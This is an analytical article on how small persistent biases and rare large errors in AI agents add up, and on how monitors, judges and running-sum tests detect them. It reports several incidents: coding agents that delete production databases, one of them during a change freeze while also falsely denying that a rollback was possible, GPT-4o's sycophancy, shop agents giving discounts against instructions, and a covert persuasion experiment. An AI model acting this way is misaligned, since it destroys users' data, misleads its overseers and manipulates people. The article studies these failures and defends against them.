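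Each term is the cost of one action compared with what the rule would have done, and the terms add up exactly to the total. Shen and colleagues restarted coding agents and let the same agent continue each time, so its usual mistakes affected every continuation. When an outside rule takes over instead, a fifty-cent overpayment lowers W by fifty cents, even if the agent overpays on every order.

The comparison requires identical customers, weather and deliveries in every restart. Otherwise, the effect of a rainy week could be mistaken for the effect of a bad decision. Wodecki and colleagues' simulator fixes its random events before a run begins and can branch from any point in a completed run. In one example, a factory assembled four monitors one period late. This reduced its final cash by 208, but 200 of that was a customer payment that had not yet arrived, and the actual loss was a late-delivery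 penalty of 8. A test that scored only final cash would have overstated the loss by a factor of 26.

Once every action has a cost, researchers can separate the few large losses from the many small ones. They can't detect a persistent bias from these costs alone, because ordering too much and ordering too little both lose money. They need to compare each quantity or price with the reference and average the signed differences over many runs and several simulated worlds. They can then correct every decision by that average and replay the business to see how much money the bias cost. Most of the remaining loss, apart from the large errors, comes from noise.

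Researchers have to average separately for each kind of decision, or errors like those with the snacks and the drinks will cancel out and look like noise. The parts may also interact. If an agent charges too much and stocks too little, its high prices reduce demand and make the low stock less harmful. Correcting only the prices would then leave more shelves empty. Researchers would have to make the corrections in different orders and report how much the answer changes.

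Cheng and colleagues propose a simpler experiment to test the effect of a single known mistake. They would save the state of a vending business just before the agent stocks the machine, then run the business from that point twice, with identical copies of the agent. Both copies would have the same cash, stock and future customers, but only one would be told a rule about which products fit which slots. The difference in later profit would measure the value of correcting that mistake.

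Five or six runs are usually enough to reveal a large persistent loss, but rare errors require far more. To be 95% confident that disasters occur in fewer than 1% of runs, a developer needs about 300 runs without one. Andon Labs puts the price of a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 at $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so 300 runs would cost about $31,000 with Sol or $243,000 with Astra. The number of runs needed is one reason these benchmarks provide much better evidence about steady losses than about rare ones.

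## Agents and chatbots in real use

Few developers can afford to simulate hundreds of years of an agent's work, but companies now run agents on real work so often that even very rare errors happen. The public hears only about the errors that somebody noticed and chose to publish, so real use is better evidence that small persistent biases and rare large errors both cause losses than of how those losses compare.

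### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose tools build software from plain-language requests. Although the project was under a freeze that prohibited changes to live systems, the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data.

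Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes. If Lemkin had kept believing the agent's false statement, he could have lost the data permanently. The agent could do the damage because Replit did not yet automatically separate live databases from development databases. Replit later added that separation and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

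PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use for reservations and payments, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used a single command, and the deletion took nine seconds.

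gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) describes several ordinary protections that were missing. PocketOS had created the agent's access token for managing web domains, without knowing that the token also allowed its holder to delete live data. Railway's interface didn't require confirmation before deleting data. Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup elsewhere was three months old. The outage lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, and tightened its deletion rules.

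In both cases, the final loss was much smaller than it first appeared, for reasons that had little to do with the agent. The size of a rare large error (L in the purchasing example) depends on permissions and backups as much as on the model. PocketOS would have lost three months of data if Railway had been unable to recover the volume, and almost nothing if the token had covered only web domains.

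These errors may also be less random than they look. The PocketOS agent deleted data to get past an obstacle, as did some agents that ran out of disk space in benchmark runs. The Replit agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Two cases are too few to show that such obstacles often trigger these errors.

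### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please), a problem that no backup or permission setting would have helped with. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

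This bias was in a chatbot rather than an agent on a long task, so it built up across conversations instead of across the steps of one run. It resembles the example of the hundred purchasing agents that all overpay, but on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to its training rewards. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. The new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

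OpenAI's tests missed the problem for different reasons. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. But this test relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped make the model sycophantic, so it was biased in the same direction as the model and could be expected to favor a more flattering one.

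Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user's rating of one reply doesn't measure the effect of a month of such replies.

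OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. So a bias can be noticed quickly if it is strong, appears suddenly and affects people who remember the previous version. A much weaker bias, or one that had been there from the start, might have lasted far longer. OpenAI did not estimate how much harm the update caused, so that harm can't be compared with the harm from a deleted database.

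### Discounts in real shops

Physical vending businesses provide a cost in money. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system. It lost money, mostly through decisions that favoured the customer:

- It quoted prices for metal cubes without researching their cost, and so sold them at a loss.
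- It gave employees a 25% discount, though they made up about 99% of its customers.
- It let people talk it into further discounts and gave some items away.
- It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

When an employee questioned the staff discount, Claudius announced it would eliminate discount codes but was offering them again within days. A bias can therefore persist after the agent has acknowledged it and promised to change.

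The steepest fall in the shop's value came after Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. This loss came from the same habit of quoting low prices as many of the smaller losses, though an investigator who looked only at the graph might call it a single large error.

Andon Labs found the same tendency in a wider trial. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, run by agents using six different models. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. The agents often gave discounts after explicit instructions not to.

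One Andon Labs agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000, about three and a half times the total sales it reported for all seven machines. After someone questioned the promotion's finances, the agent asked the company for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

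This single decision was a large error, but the agent made it because of a persistent bias towards pleasing customers. In such a case, a developer can't rank small biases and rare large errors as separate faults. The same bias costs a little on most sales and a lot when a customer finds a request that exploits it, so correcting it would reduce both losses.

### How the shops improved

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase of the office trial, the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers these required checks among the most effective changes.

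A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less successful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anyone who tracked only discounts would have concluded that the bias was mostly gone, when part of it had moved to refunds and store credits. Anthropic notes that both agents used the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

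Some of the improvement may also have come from an easier environment, because the customers, Anthropic's employees, had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Wall Street Journal reporters, who took over a version of the shop to test it, still found ways to get free goods.

By June 2026, Andon Labs considered the vending problem nearly solved. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), its co-founder Lukas Petersson said that after six months the business was doing so well that it became "a bit boring", and he doubted that people could do much better. The company benefits if people believe this, and the article gives no financial accounts to support it. In a live trial with about 25 Fortune journalists, another Andon agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything the night before the event,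 and the goods arrived just in time.

The company's café in Stockholm has been harder to run. In a 2026 talk, Petersson said that the café had lost 6,000 (he didn't name the currency) over a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that the agent had once given a customer a 99% discount. Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, which seemed to do better and was much harder to manipulate. It refused to give a free item to an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers, though the offer might have been a good deal. But Gemini had managed the café during its launch, when publicity and demand were unusual, so the results don't show how much changing the model helped.

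The café also provides an example of an error that would never cause an incident. Asked to justify the opening hours, GPT-5.5 examined past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because nobody bought anything outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. If longer hours would be profitable, the café loses a little every day, and its sales records don't show the loss. The only way to find out whether longer hours would be profitable is to try them.

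### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether small tilts like these add up to change people's opinions. They built a chatbot that worked like the commercial ones and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot was to argue only when there was a natural opening, and at most once per conversation.

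Two other groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same subject.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
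| 95% confidence interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert effect on support for the payment was too small to distinguish from zero, and it did not clearly grow over time. In weekly surveys, the difference from the other groups stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered more chances to bring up the subject heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but their views did not shift any more.

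This counts against the assumption that a bias repeated often enough must have a large effect. Simple addition holds only if each push reaches its target and lasts. Suppose each push shifts an opinion by a, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next push. After n pushes the total is

a(1 − r<sup>n</sup>)/(1 − r),

which can never exceed a/(1 − r). In an earlier test with the same participants, Velez and colleagues found that a conversation in favour of social media shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. If opinions fade steadily at that rate, about 84% of a shift survives each week. Eight weekly pushes would then add up to less than five times the effect of one, and even endless weekly pushes would never exceed about six and a half times.

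However, the experiment is a weak test of many small pushes, because most people received very few. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. People who gave the chatbot the most openings heard an average of 1.87 persuasive arguments, and those who gave it the fewest heard 0.78, a difference of only about one. Each push was also much weaker, with a median of 54 words about basic income per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

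The open conversation also had an advantage in timing, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the overall figure. This group was not randomly chosen, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the effect fading over time.

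The purchasing agent makes its own choices, so it can overpay without persuading anyone. Its bias affects every order rather than one conversation in thirty, and the fifty cents it lost last month stay lost, whereas a changed opinion may revert. In the formula, r is 1 and the total is n·a. The persuasion result is more relevant to an agent that recommends purchases to a human buyer, who can ignore or forget its advice.

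Velez and colleagues note that even an average shift this small could matter in a close election if a company pushed many users in the same direction.

### Why incident counts cannot rank the two

A deletion tends to leave a public record because customers lose access, the founder posts an angry account, and journalists write about it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, has entries for both deletions, including its *SaaStr* page. The second also has an entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

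A tilt is reported only if somebody compares totals with what they should have been. The 100 purchasing agents, for example, together lose about $50,000 to overpayment and the same amount to large errors. If people report every large error but nobody audits the prices, a database of these reports will contain about 50 large errors and no tilts.

More generally, if N<sub>L</sub> large errors and N<sub>T</sub> tilts occur, and the chances that someone reports them are q<sub>L</sub> and q<sub>T</sub>, the expected ratio of reports is

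(N<sub>L</sub>/N<sub>T</sub>) × (q<sub>L</sub>/q<sub>T</sub>).

The chance that either a small bias or a large error gets reported is unknown. Companies may also keep large errors quiet, particularly if they recover the data, so databases probably miss many of them. Nobody can calculate the true ratio of small biases to large errors from the reports without knowing how much more often the biases go unreported.

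Even a complete count of incidents would not measure the losses, because a small persistent bias that affects millions of conversations counts as at most one incident, as does a deletion that the cloud provider reverses within days. The biases that become public are also unusual. Hundreds of millions of people used GPT-4o, and Anthropic and Andon Labs ran their shops as experiments and published the results.

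A fair comparison would add up all the losses from a set of deployments chosen before their outcomes were known. Andon Labs' vending machines come closest, because in 2025 its staff could still read almost every exchange with customers. But those customers worked at AI and technology companies and usually tried to trick the agents several times a day, so the machines probably lost more to both discounts and large errors than an ordinary business would.

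## Why monitors built for visible failures miss gradual ones

Many monitors examine an agent's actions one at a time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks each action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives mass file deletion as an example. There is no reason for such a monitor to block an order that costs fifty cents too much, and doing so would be a nuisance to users.

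Other monitors check only whether the agent completes its task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) points out that these detect a failure only after it has happened, because no earlier step looks unusual in isolation. It recommends adding lightweight checks on individual steps. Those should help when one wrong step leads to others, but an agent with a small persistent bias could pass every check.

### An alarm on each order and an alarm on the total

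Suppose a company knows the fair price of everything it buys and sets an alarm for any order that costs over $20 more than that. The purchasing agent's prices have a standard deviation of $5, so the threshold is four standard deviations. If the noise follows a normal distribution, an unbiased agent will set off the alarm on average about once in 32,000 orders, and an agent that overpays by an average of $0.50 will set it off about once in 21,000. Even after that wait, an alarm would be weak evidence of a bias, since the bias makes an alarm only 1.5 times as likely.

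The total is much more informative. After 1,000 orders, the bias has shifted the total $500 from zero, which is about 3.2 times the total's standard deviation of $158. The table compares the two kinds of alarm, with thresholds set so that both have the same chance of a false alarm over 1,000 orders.

| Alarm | Chance with no fault | Chance with a $0.50 tilt | With one $1,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|
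| Any order over $20 too expensive | 3% | 5% | Goes off at that order |
| Total over $295 too high after 1,000 orders | 3% | 90% | Goes off after the last order |

Lowering the threshold for single orders doesn't help much. At $10, an unbiased agent would set off about 23 alarms in 1,000 orders and the biased one about 29, a difference that could easily be chance. Somebody would also have to investigate those orders and would find little wrong with any of them. Counting every order above the fair price, however small the difference, would work better. The unbiased agent should have about 500 of these and the biased one about 540, which is 2.5 standard deviations more.

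### Comparing a run with its task

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studied runs in which every step used ordinary tools but the agent moved away from what the user had authorised. It first tested nine measures of single steps, such as a language model's uncertainty about the action, using three models. It reports the results as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a bad case scores higher than a good one, and guessing would give 50%. The best combination of measure and model reached 73.5%, and one uncertainty measure stayed between 47% and 56%.

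The team then had a language model score completed runs on whether the agent stayed within its role, pursued the user's goal and had evidence for what it did. These scores reached an AUC of more than 97% with each of three models. The main difference was that the model now compared the agent's behaviour with the task. The improvement did not come from adding up small deviations, because the team represented each run by its single most deviant step. To make the same kind of comparison for the purchasing agent, a monitor would need the fair price.

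He and colleagues also built a monitor, RGE, that works while the agent is still running. Before the run, a language model lists what the task requires. After each step, the model fills in a fixed form about what the agent did, and set formulas convert the form into deviations from the agent's role, goal and evidence. The monitor combines these into one score, u<sub>t</sub>, and adds it to a running total that gradually fades:

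s<sub>t</sub> = 0.85·s<sub>t−1</sub> + u<sub>t</sub>.

It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.65, and some other patterns can also trigger one.

In one run, the agent had to turn a computer's volume to maximum. It finished at step 4 but kept checking its work. The next two steps scored 0.47 and 0.38, both too low to cause an alarm alone, but together they brought the total to 0.78. In a run on a financial question, two unnecessary checks scored 0.33 and 0.35. The total peaked at 0.64, just below the threshold, so the monitor raised no alarm, though one more such step would have triggered it.

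Because the monitor's total partly fades between steps, it levels off at about 6.7x when every step adds the same deviation x. A constant deviation below 0.0975 per step therefore never brings the total to the threshold, however long the run. If the company tracked the purchasing agent's prices with a total that faded at this rate, the tilt would move that total by only about 0.35 standard deviations, even after a million orders.

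RGE needs some fading because its scores can't be negative. The small deviations in a harmless run therefore never cancel out, and without fading their total would eventually set off the alarm in any long run. A plain total works for prices because deviations above and below the fair price can cancel out.

### When the monitor can't see that the task is finished

He and colleagues tested RGE on 248 runs involving desktop software, financial reports and clinical records. With either GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B as its language model, RGE had an F1 score above 93% in all three areas on runs that departed from the task at an identifiable step, and it raised no alarm in at least 95.8% of harmless runs.

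This is only limited evidence that RGE can detect gradual failures. The runs averaged about eight steps, and in a test with Qwen3.5-9B, the alarm typically came at the departure or one step later. A monitor given the task could therefore detect most of the departures almost immediately.

RGE did much worse on runs in which the agent seemed to be doing its task but left something unfinished, relied on weak evidence or continued after it had finished. With GPT-4o, it caught 30 of 31 such runs on desktop tasks, but only 2 of 56 on financial and clinical ones. He and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the monitor can see that the task is complete. If the task is to turn the volume up to its maximum, any work after that is clearly unnecessary, but when the task consists of reading and reasoning, nothing outside the agent changes when it finishes, so pointless checks look like careful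 work.

They argue, correctly in principle, that adjusting the threshold cannot supply the missing evidence, but the threshold does explain some of the poor results. With Qwen3.5-9B, a more sensitive setting raised the F1 score for these runs on clinical tasks from 18% to 42%, with no false alarms on the 30 harmless runs.

The team also tested several existing monitors, at their default settings, on the runs that departed from their task. A safety judge given one step at a time had an average F1 score of 29%. Giving it three steps raised this to 32%, and a different judge given the whole run scored 30%, so more context helped little without a comparison to the task. A monitor with fixed rules against deleting files, uploading data and opening system files caught none of these runs. All of these monitors were designed to detect dangerous actions, so the results show that monitors for visible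 dangers don't transfer to this problem, not that they are bad at detecting those dangers.

### Small errors that judges overlook

Another approach is to have a language model grade every step and then add up the grades. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared grades from 20 models with those of human experts, who labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, matched 81.6% of the experts' labels. The two models that the paper examined most closely labelled too many steps as correct.

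Fan and colleagues read through the judges' mistakes and found that judges overlook factual errors and broken rules, especially when these are small or hidden in long texts. They did not measure how often this happens. On the longest quarter of runs, the judges' accuracy per step fell by 4 to 13 points, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points. Judges also struggled to find the first error in the runs that Rahman and colleagues annotated.

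Even a perfect judge could miss the purchasing agent's bias under this scheme, because slightly overpriced orders would probably still count as correct. Adding up grades reveals a bias only if each grade records part of the error. A price difference in cents does this, but a three-value label usually doesn't.

Fan and colleagues also conclude that failures come from accumulated mistakes rather than a single one, since failed runs contain a higher share of wrong steps. Their labelling rule weakens this argument, because annotators marked every step that depended on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrected it, so a single mistake could raise that share.

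### How false alarms add up

If a monitor has a chance f of raising a false alarm at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of n steps is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 10% in a run of ten steps, 63% in a hundred and almost 100% in a thousand. Keeping it at 5% for a thousand steps requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step, which for normally distributed noise means a threshold of 3.9 standard deviations. Longer runs need higher thresholds, so the monitor misses larger errors.

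*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) compared judging solutions step by step with judging them whole. Eight models looked for errors in 237 written solutions to hard physics questions. In the step-by-step version, a model saw only the solution up to the current step, and a single alarm flagged the whole solution. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed, was 0.614 for step-by-step judging and 0.637 for whole-solution judging.

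Yeadon and colleagues warn that when a monitor judges every step, longer solutions give it more chances to raise a false alarm. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the sound solutions when judging step by step, which would make it useless for deciding when to interrupt an agent. Claude Fable 5 flagged only about 3%.

But the experiment doesn't show that judging step by step caused these false alarms. When DeepSeek V4 Flash was given whole solutions, it flagged even more of the sound ones, about 92%, while Fable 5 flagged about 4%. The small fall in average accuracy seems to come mostly from missed errors, which rose from 38% to 42%. Hiding the later steps may have caused this rise, since a wrong conclusion can reveal an earlier mistake.

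The solutions were also short. The flawed ones typically had 10 to 13 steps, and accumulation becomes a serious problem only in much longer runs. If Fable 5's 3% false-alarm rate came from ten independent decisions per solution, the same rate per decision would produce at least one false alarm in about 97% of sound runs of 1,000 steps. The real figure would be lower if false alarms clustered in the same runs.

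### Checks that agents write for themselves

Agents can also write their own monitors. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied agents that write a program to do a task, run it, examine its failures and improve it. The finished program runs without the agent. In some versions, the researchers told the agent to include checks on the conditions the program relied on.

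The researchers then changed the environment, such as by altering what an action did, and counted a failure if the program's performance fell by more than half. They compared the agents' own checks with two outside monitors. The first, a general monitor, learned the normal range of many recorded quantities from 20 ordinary runs. The second, an outcome rule, raised an alarm when the number of successes fell below half its usual level. The table covers programs written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

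| Share of failures missed | Arcade game Seaquest | Arcade game Kangaroo | Managing server capacity | Reports from office-style apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own checks | 52% | 55% | 64% | 89% |
| General monitor | 5% | 18% | 0% | 61% |
| Outcome rule | 7% | 9% | 8% | Not available |

In a fifth task, a survival game, the agents' own checks caught all eight failures, while the general monitor was useless because it raised alarms on 68% of normal days. The exact percentages are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures. In Seaquest, five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures.

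One Seaquest program shows how a check can miss a total failure. The player steers a submarine that rescues divers, and the program checked that reaching a diver increased the number on board by one. Cao and colleagues then made the divers swim away from the submarine. The program never reached another diver, so the check never applied, and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

Counting how often each check applied would have revealed the problem. When the researchers compared these counts with those from normal runs, the share of missed Seaquest failures fell from 52% to 15%. Codex also wrote better checks after the researchers told it that its checks were the only thing that would call it back. In a separate set of Seaquest programs, it then missed 6% of failures, compared with 69% under the standard instructions, and every new program checked that rescues kept happening within a certain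 time. Three open models given the same information still missed at least 84% of failures in the app task.

Missing these failures mattered because Codex could usually fix them. When the researchers called it back, it repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had set off no alarm. In reconstructed ten-day deployments, programs achieved 46% of their normal results with the agent's own checks and 81% with the general monitor. Keeping the agent's own checks but making every repair perfect raised the 46% by only one percentage point.

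These were large failures with sudden causes, so the experiment doesn't directly test small persistent biases. The outcome rule would miss an agent that consistently overpaid by 5%, and the general monitor would miss a bias that was there from the start, because it uses the program's own record as its baseline. In the first three tasks, the general monitor also raised alarms in 52% to 69% of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked.

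### The case for stopping single actions

Alarms on single actions are still necessary because a monitor has to stop an irreversible error before it happens. PocketOS's agent deleted a live database in nine seconds, and a monitor that adds up evidence would have reported the deletion only afterwards. Detecting a small bias late costs much less. If the company whose agent overpays needs 1,000 orders to discover the bias, it loses about $500, half the cost of one large error.

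Large errors are also often easy to detect. The $1,000 error is 200 standard deviations above the fair price, so almost any threshold would catch it. But some dangerous actions are harder to recognise. A keyword search would have missed most of the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found, which is a reason to use a language model instead. People can also check each action, but Vorwerck notes in *Running auto mode in production* (2026) that human reviewers become the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or many run in parallel.

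Factories face the same choice when they monitor a production process. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, compares an alarm on single measurements, set at three standard deviations, with an alarm on a running sum. The table shows how many measurements each alarm takes on average to go off after a lasting shift in the process.

| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Alarm on single measurements | Alarm on a running sum |
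|---|---|---|
| No shift (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The running sum detects small shifts about four times as fast as limits on single measurements, with fewer false alarms, but it is slower for shifts of three standard deviations or more. The chapter notes that factories often use both. Lucas, an industrial statistician, evaluated a combined scheme in which the limits speed up the detection of large shifts. The purchasing agent's tilt is only 0.1 standard deviations, smaller than any shift in the table, so a company would have to tune the running sum for a shift that small. If the company checked the sum after every order, it would also need a formal sequential test to control false alarms.

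Catching large errors separately also makes the tilt easier to detect in the total. If the agent makes a $1,000 error once in 2,000 orders and these errors stay in the total, the total's standard deviation over 1,000 orders rises from $158 to $724. The $500 from the tilt is then 0.7 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. If the company stops the large errors as they occur and leaves them out of the total, the $500 is again 3.2 standard deviations.

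## What a detector of accumulated bias needs

The running total reveals the purchasing agent's bias because the company knows every fair price and checks only once, after 1,000 orders. Few companies have a complete list of fair prices, and most would rather check continuously. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the parts of a monitoring system: a score for each interaction, an estimate of how that score normally behaves, a rule that raises an alarm when the score persistently departs from normal, and a response such as an audit or a suspension. A detector of small biases also needs a way to combine evidence from many runs, because a single run rarely contains enough.

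### A quantity to add up

For purchases, the natural score is the price paid minus the fair price, which records both the size and the direction of each error. When developers can't measure the loss directly, they often use signs of quality instead, and these can improve even as the loss grows.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested how well models keep track of budgets, stocks and similar records over 100 turns of conversation, with one question per turn. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% near the end. Over the same period, the similarity between its repeated replies to one question rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so an alarm for falling similarity would not have gone off. Agreement between the final answers did fall slowly, from 0.79 to 0.64, but only after most of the accuracy was gone.

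Human grading measures the loss better but costs more. One compromise is to have a cheap model grade everything and use a few human labels to correct its grades. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on a small question-answering model whose questions gradually became too hard. The error rate passed the permitted level at time 280, but the combined method did not raise an alarm until about 500, only slightly before the comparison method at about 530.

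### A reference that does not come from the agent

Many detectors learn what is normal from an early period and raise an alarm when later behaviour differs. They can't find a bias that was there from the start, however much data they collect. Finding one requires either an outside reference, such as market prices, or paired choices. Paired choices reveal only preferences for features that somebody thought to switch.

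In Şenol's conversations, accuracy began falling at turn one and dropped from about 60% to about 10% within twenty turns, even when the questions never became harder. The conversations meant to define normal behaviour were themselves losing accuracy, so they contained no healthy period for a detector to learn from.

A detector whose baseline keeps updating can also miss slow changes. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that exchanged answers to questions, some of whose correct answers changed over time. Fixed limits raised repeated alarms as the agents learned new facts. Limits based on the last 200 time steps avoided this, but they also adapted to sabotage. The alarm was clear when one agent switched to giving useless replies over ten steps, but when the switch took 800 steps, the system stayed mostly within the limits while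 the other agents' accuracy slowly declined.

The same would happen with purchases. If an agent's average overpayment grows by a tenth of a cent per order, the average over its last 200 orders is only about ten cents below the current level. After 1,000 orders the agent overpays by $1 per order, but the monitor still measures a gap of about ten cents. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss slow sabotage. Comparing the purchasing agent's orders with an outside price reduces the problem, because that price follows the market whatever the agent does.

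An outside reference must also be accurate. With noise of $5 per order, a baseline estimated from 100 orders has a standard error of $0.50, as large as the tilt. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much such errors matter when a system tests whether a stored shortcut is good enough to replace live reasoning. The test was meant to approve a borderline shortcut at most 5% of the time. In their example, estimating the accuracy of live reasoning from 20 runs raised the approval rate to 34%, and with 1,000 runs it was still 8%. They avoid the estimate by running both methods on the same question and testing the difference.

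### How many orders a test needs

Suppose the company does have the right prices and plans a single test. It accepts a 5% chance of accusing an unbiased agent and wants a 90% chance of catching the tilt. The number of orders required is

n = ((1.645 + 1.282)·s/d)²,

where s is the noise per order, d is the tilt, and the two numbers are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 90%. With s = $5 and d = $0.50, the company needs about 860 orders. Halving the tilt quadruples this to about 3,400, and a tilt of ten cents takes about 21,000.

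Reducing the noise has an equally strong effect. Much of the $5 may come from the market, because some quotes arrive on expensive days. If the company runs a simple purchasing rule on the same quotes and records how much the agent's cost differs from the rule's, those fluctuations cancel. If that cuts the noise to $1, about 35 orders would be enough.

Pooling copies of the agent saves time too. A hundred copies with the same bias and independent noise reach a total of 860 orders after about nine each. If the noise in any two copies' simultaneous orders has a correlation of 0.1, each copy has to place about 93 orders instead.

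Şenol derives a similar formula for accuracy. In a window of W turns pooled over m conversations, the smallest drop that a simple threshold can reliably find is

(z<sub>1−α</sub>·σ<sub>0</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>·σ<sub>1</sub>)/√(mW),

where α is the false alarm rate, β is the chance of detection, the z values are the corresponding points of the normal distribution, and σ<sub>0</sub> and σ<sub>1</sub> are the standard deviations of a single answer's correctness before and after the drop. For a model that starts at 80% accuracy, with a window of 20 turns, a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, this is 24 percentage points in one conversation, 10 in six and 5 in eighteen. A monitor that watches one conversation at a time can therefore miss a substantial decline simply because the conversation is too short.

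### Checking after every order with CUSUM

The 860-order test is valid only if the company runs it once. If the company repeats it after every order, an unbiased agent will eventually fail by chance. Summing from the first order also delays detection of a bias that starts later, because the earlier unbiased orders dilute it.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, handles both problems. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control. Let x<sub>t</sub> be the overpayment on order t, which is negative if the agent got a bargain. The sum C starts at zero, and after each order the company updates it:

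C<sub>t</sub> = max(0, C<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − d/2).

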